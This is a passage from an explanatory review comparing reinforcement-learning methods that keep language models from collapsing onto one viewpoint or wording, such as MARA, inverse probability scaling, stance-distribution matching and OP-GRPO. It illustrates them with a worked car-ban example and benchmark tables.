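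Both remedies operate on texts, regardless of the opinions expressed. A model that always recommends a phased ban, in eight equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 2.08. A model that recommends a phased ban half the time and no ban the other half, with one wording for each, has an entropy of only 0.69. The bonus is therefore larger for the model with one opinion. Similarly, the KL penalty is the same whether a model loses a phrasing or an argument, if the reference model wrote both equally often.

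Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Split*, provide some evidence of this from stories. They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 mathematics problems using GRPO, with and without a bonus for high-entropy tokens. The bonus raised average entropy per token on test questions from 0.44 to 0.61 bits without lowering accuracy. But when the models wrote stories, their scores for variation in wording between stories were nearly the same, at 60.7 with the bonus and 60.3 without.

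Their own method did better by training the model to switch into a separate high-entropy mode in response to a system prompt. In that mode, the wording measure reached 65.3, and the creativity score GPT-5 gave rose from 57.7 before training to 62.5. However, average accuracy on the test questions was 71.5%, compared with 75.2% in the normal mode. These models never trained on stories, and the study did not measure differences in plot or viewpoint.

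Entropy bonuses can also make training unstable. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* trained on ethical and opinion questions, and in its pilot runs entropy collapsed after about 70 steps despite the bonus. The paper cites earlier work in which a small bonus did not improve on the baseline and a large one made entropy explode.

### Making all good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts rewards to offset the reference model's preferences. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the program picks the one that the reference model finds most likely and uses it as an anchor, $z$. It then replaces the reward of every good answer with

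$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the car example with $\tau=0.5$, the phased ban is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.7. The reference model assigns the case against any ban a third of the phased ban's probability, so that case receives a reward of $0.7+0.04\ln 3\approx0.744$. The bonus exactly offsets the lower reference probability, so each of the two answers ends up with half the probability. The tram history's probability remains negligible.

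MARA needs no classifier or embedding model to judge diversity, because the training program already has the probabilities. But it equalises the probabilities of good texts, so each viewpoint's share depends on how many good texts express it. If forty good texts recommend a phased ban and ten oppose any ban, the optimal policy recommends a phased ban 80% of the time and opposes any ban 20% of the time. Long or oddly worded answers have low reference probabilities, so they earn large bonuses if the reward model still scores them above the threshold. A contested view that scores below the threshold gets no bonus, so if $\tau$ were 0.65 in the car example, the case against any ban would stay at 2.7%.

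GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, but in many MARA runs it gave both about equally often. For a test without checkable answers, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 WildChat prompts with a reward model, and counted an answer as good if it was in an upper percentile of its batch. They added MARA to RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not rescale the bonus. The table shows results on NoveltyBench's curated prompts, with ten answers to each. The last column comes from a reward model not used in training.

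| Training | Distinct answers | Embedding distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The counts have standard errors of about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version is indistinguishable from GRPO and the forward-KL version is probably better. Embedding distance fell under every method. The results show that MARA can raise quality without reducing the number of distinct answers. They don't show that it can prevent a severe loss, because plain GRPO lost almost no distinct answers in this experiment, unlike in the Darling paper.

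### Dividing rewards by how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling to break the feedback loop that favours common answers. It divides an answer's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. In their model of separate outcomes, training then settles at

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for outcome $i$. Considering only the two competent answers, with rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, the phased ban gets 54% of the probability and the case against any ban gets 46%. A small difference in reward leads to a small difference in frequency, as one would want when a judge barely prefers one answer.

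The same rule also produces bad answers too often. With the tram history included, the shares are 44%, 37.5% and 19%, so almost one answer in five is off topic. As with Darling, the result also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward would change the shares to 50%, 40% and 10%, and the formula makes no sense for the negative scores that many reward models produce.

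In the GRPO version, the program estimates each outcome's probability from its share of the group and sets a minimum for that estimate to prevent extreme rewards. Suppose seven of eight answers recommend a phased ban, one opposes any ban, and all eight score 0.7. Ordinary GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. But scaling changes the reward to 0.8 for each phased-ban answer and 5.6 for the other, which gives advantages of −0.38 and +2.65.

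That calculation requires something to label each answer by the position it takes, because eight free-text answers almost always differ in wording. If the program treated each text as its own outcome, every answer would have a share of one-eighth, every reward would be multiplied by eight, and GRPO's standardisation would cancel the multiplication.

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on tasks in which a program can identify each outcome. On three sets of puzzles with several valid answers, the trained model found 44%, 90% and 61% of them, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% after plain GRPO. On one set, the share found ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the minimum probability, so the method needs tuning. The method also found more distinct high-scoring molecules than a standard algorithm for drug design. None of the tests used a judge's marks or opinion questions.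 *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a related objective that sets a target distribution over the answers in each group, but it too is designed for reasoning tasks.

### Prescribing a mix of positions

Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the mix directly. Let $p_\pi(s)$ be the probability that the model's answer takes position $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the target share for that position. Their objective keeps the usual reward and KL penalty, written $J(\pi)$, and adds a constraint:

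$$\text{maximise } J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)\le\delta$$

where $\delta$ is how far the mix may stray from the target. If $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the best policy without the constraint, the best policy with it is

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y)\,\frac{p^*(s)}{p_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)}$$

for an answer $y$ that takes position $s$. The fraction is the same for all answers with that position. The constraint therefore changes how often each position appears but leaves the relative probabilities of different arguments for it unchanged. The answers against a car ban would be the ones the judge scores highest, but they might all make the same argument.

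In practice, training replaces the constraint with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the distance from the target. (As before, these weights are the inverses of the ones Dierking and colleagues use.) The share of each position is then a compromise between the ordinary optimum and the target:

$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

Suppose the target for the car question is 60% of answers for a phased ban and 40% against any ban. With $\beta=0.04$, a penalty of $\lambda=0.04$ raises the share of answers against any ban from 2.7% to 12%, and $\lambda=0.4$ raises it to 33%. Weakening the KL penalty no longer eliminates these answers. As $\beta$ falls to zero, their share approaches 34% with $\lambda=0.4$, but only 5% with $\lambda=0.04$.

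The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two LLM judges. One identifies which prompts raise the value in question, and the other rates each answer on a scale between two opposing positions. Estimating the distribution of stances separately for each prompt would take many samples, so the method pools the ratings from all the relevant prompts and compares the pooled distribution with the target.

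Pooling weakens the guarantee for any single question. A model that always supports a car ban and always opposes a ban on bottled water could match a target of half support and half opposition to regulation, but everyone who asked about cars would get the same view. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled target is more natural because a user rarely needs a different stance each time they repeat a request. That is a reasonable goal for one user, but it does not ensure that the public sees several views on each issue.

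The evidence so far comes from the two preliminary group-sampled runs described earlier, in which the reward favoured one side of a cultural value. Dierking and colleagues report that as the models moved towards that side, their answers on a second value moved closer to the target mix for that value. This suggests that training can favour one side of one value while achieving a mix of answers on another. Combining the two aims is harder when the judge favours one side of the same question on which the developer wants a mix.

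### Rewarding an answer for covering several perspectives

A prescribed mix can still give each user only one view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) instead rewards the model for including many perspectives in one answer. The method, OP-GRPO, uses situations from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a language model generated the perspectives and people reviewed them. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers made sure every situation had at least five distinct reference perspectives.

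The model first learns from 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a prose summary. During GRPO, a small embedding model compares each listed perspective with each reference perspective. The program accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match and their similarity exceeds a threshold. It then removes both and repeats the search. This prevents one vague sentence about fairness from counting as a match for four different references. The program also masks words from the prompt to keep opposing views on car bans from matching just because both mention cars.

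The reward gives up to 1.5 for coverage, the share of reference perspectives that have a match. It adds up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that are not near-copies of one another, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

Each part of the design affected the result. Without one-to-one matching, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.4 instead of 54.6 on situations with five references. Without the uniqueness reward, coverage hardly changed, but answers kept getting longer during training as the model padded its lists. When uniqueness had the same weight as coverage, the score fell to 43.7.

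The main test uses an NLI model to estimate how strongly an answer implies each reference perspective. Before OP-GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 16.6 when the prompt did not ask for several perspectives and 27.2 when it did. After OP-GRPO, it averaged 46.7 with a prompt that did not ask for them. The rise to 46.7 includes the effect of the supervised examples. Because the comparison has no model trained only on those examples, it does not show how much GRPO added.

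The test situations also come from the same dataset as the training situations. OP-Bench, a separate benchmark, covers social opinions and political policy, and a Gemini model judges the answers. The table compares models that were asked for several perspectives with trained models that were not asked for them.

| Model | ValuePrism test | OP-Bench, all | OP-Bench, political policy |
|---|---|---|---|
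| Qwen2.5-3B, asked | 27.2 | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 | 0.273 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 27.3 | 0.337 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 | 0.363 |
| GPT-5.4, asked | 39.2 | 0.441 | 0.376 |

For the smaller model, the advantage over prompting shrinks from 72% on the ValuePrism test to 10% on OP-Bench and 6% on OP-Bench's political questions. The larger model keeps more of its advantage, with 27% on OP-Bench and 37% on the political questions. GPT-5.4 scored well below both trained models on the ValuePrism test but above them on OP-Bench. Fu and colleagues have therefore shown that GRPO training can produce answers that cover more political views, but much of the gain on the ValuePrism test probably reflects learning what ValuePrism's perspectives look like.

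### Training on roles

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* uses a method called MultiRole-R1 to train a model to consider several people's positions while it reasons. The model proposes roles likely to disagree, such as a shopkeeper and a bus passenger, and reasons from each role several times. The method keeps the most common answer for each role and joins the reasoning of three roles into one text. After fine-tuning on 2,700 of these texts, the model is then trained with GRPO, using a reward that combines accuracy and diversity. On survey questions, accuracy means giving the answer that the group in question favours.

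The diversity part of the reward averages eight measures of wording and sentence structure, so it does not capture differences of opinion. But the questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers could count the options that appeared in each answer. They also trained a control model with GRPO on accuracy alone.

| Training | Global opinion survey | Ethics | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
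| Fine-tuning on roles | 1.91 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Then GRPO, accuracy only | 1.73 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Then GRPO, accuracy and diversity | 2.07 | 1.41 | 1.44 |

Most of the increase came from fine-tuning. GRPO on accuracy alone then removed about 9% of the opinions on the survey questions, and adding the diversity reward more than reversed this loss. The accuracy-only result is one of the few measurements of plain GRPO on contested questions, although the reward was based on matching survey data rather than on a judge's preference. The differences between the last three rows are small. Only the survey questions have answers that depend on the role. The ethics and social-bias datasets have one accepted answer per question, so an additional opinion there is a mistake by the datasets' own standard.

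### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *Verbalized Sampling*, changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The software then draws one joke using the probabilities the model wrote. For the car question, the model might assign 0.5 to a phased ban, 0.3 to a full ban and 0.2 to no ban. One user in five would then see the case against any ban, even if the model almost never makes that case when asked for a single answer. The written probabilities may not match how often the model would give each answer.

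*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) suggests that much of the recovered variety comes from requesting a list. On simple questions with many valid answers, one answer covered 6% of the possibilities. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, ten answers covered 44% for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o, but a plain request for all the answers covered 48%. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 78% with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. Rewording the verbalized-sampling prompt brought it closer to the plain request, and slightly above it on Llama. The test did not cover opinion questions, where a model could list variants of one position.

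These results also show that a model can retain many answers it rarely gives by default. Prompting recovers them with little compute and works on models that a user cannot retrain, but someone has to write the prompt, and not every prompt works. Yao and colleagues found that a system prompt asking for unusual lines of thought barely changed their model's output distribution until they trained the model to respond to it. Another approach is to vary the language in which the model reasons. According to *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), combining samples from several languages covers a wider range of cultural knowledge and values.

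### Who chooses the views and their shares

Every objective implies some mix of viewpoints, whether or not the developer states one. The table shows the mixes for the three-answer car example.

| Objective | Phased ban | No ban | Trams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.04 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Standard, β = 0.4 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.04 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| MARA, threshold 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
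| Inverse probability scaling | 44% | 37.5% | 19% |
| Stance target met exactly | 60% | 40% | 0% |

A strong KL penalty increases the influence of the reference model, and therefore of its training data. Inverse probability scaling uses the judge's scores to set how often each answer appears. MARA gives equal weight to every answer above the threshold. Only the method in the last row starts from an explicit decision about how often each position should appear, so critics at least have a specific number they can dispute.

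Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose that number. A survey could supply it, but residents of the city centre, commuters and the whole country would probably give different figures for the car question, and all of them may change after a ban has been in force for a year. Matching public opinion also makes little sense on a question of fact, because some of the answers would then repeat common mistakes. Someone must therefore decide which questions are contested. In stance-distribution matching, the LLM judge that selects relevant prompts makes part of that decision, so its errors could train the model to give mixed answers to questions that aren't contested.

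OP-GRPO avoids setting shares but needs a list of defensible views, and a view missing from that list earns no coverage, however good the case for it. Fu and colleagues define the relevant range as the Overton window, the perspectives that society considers acceptable at a given time. Acceptability is a different standard from being well argued. It also changes, so a fixed training set would preserve the range of views that was acceptable when it was compiled. A language model proposed the perspectives in their data, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these may favour the values of majority groups, even after review by people from varied backgrounds.

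Another problem with attaching views to roles is that people in the same role disagree. Some shopkeepers, for example, expect a car ban to bring more customers. MultiRole-R1 keeps only the most common answer for each role, which removes this disagreement from its training data. A model trained this way might learn that shopkeepers oppose car bans and bus passengers support them.

Listing perspectives can also become a uniform style. OP-GRPO gives a higher reward to answers whose lines follow a fixed template, naming a perspective and then explaining it. The reward does not favour differences between answers to the same prompt, so the highest-scoring model could give everyone the same list. The format suits a policy question better than a request for a speech or a short piece of advice, and a model that used it everywhere would cover more perspectives but lose diversity of style and framing.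 Fu and colleagues measured coverage within answers but not variation between them, so the size of that loss is unknown.
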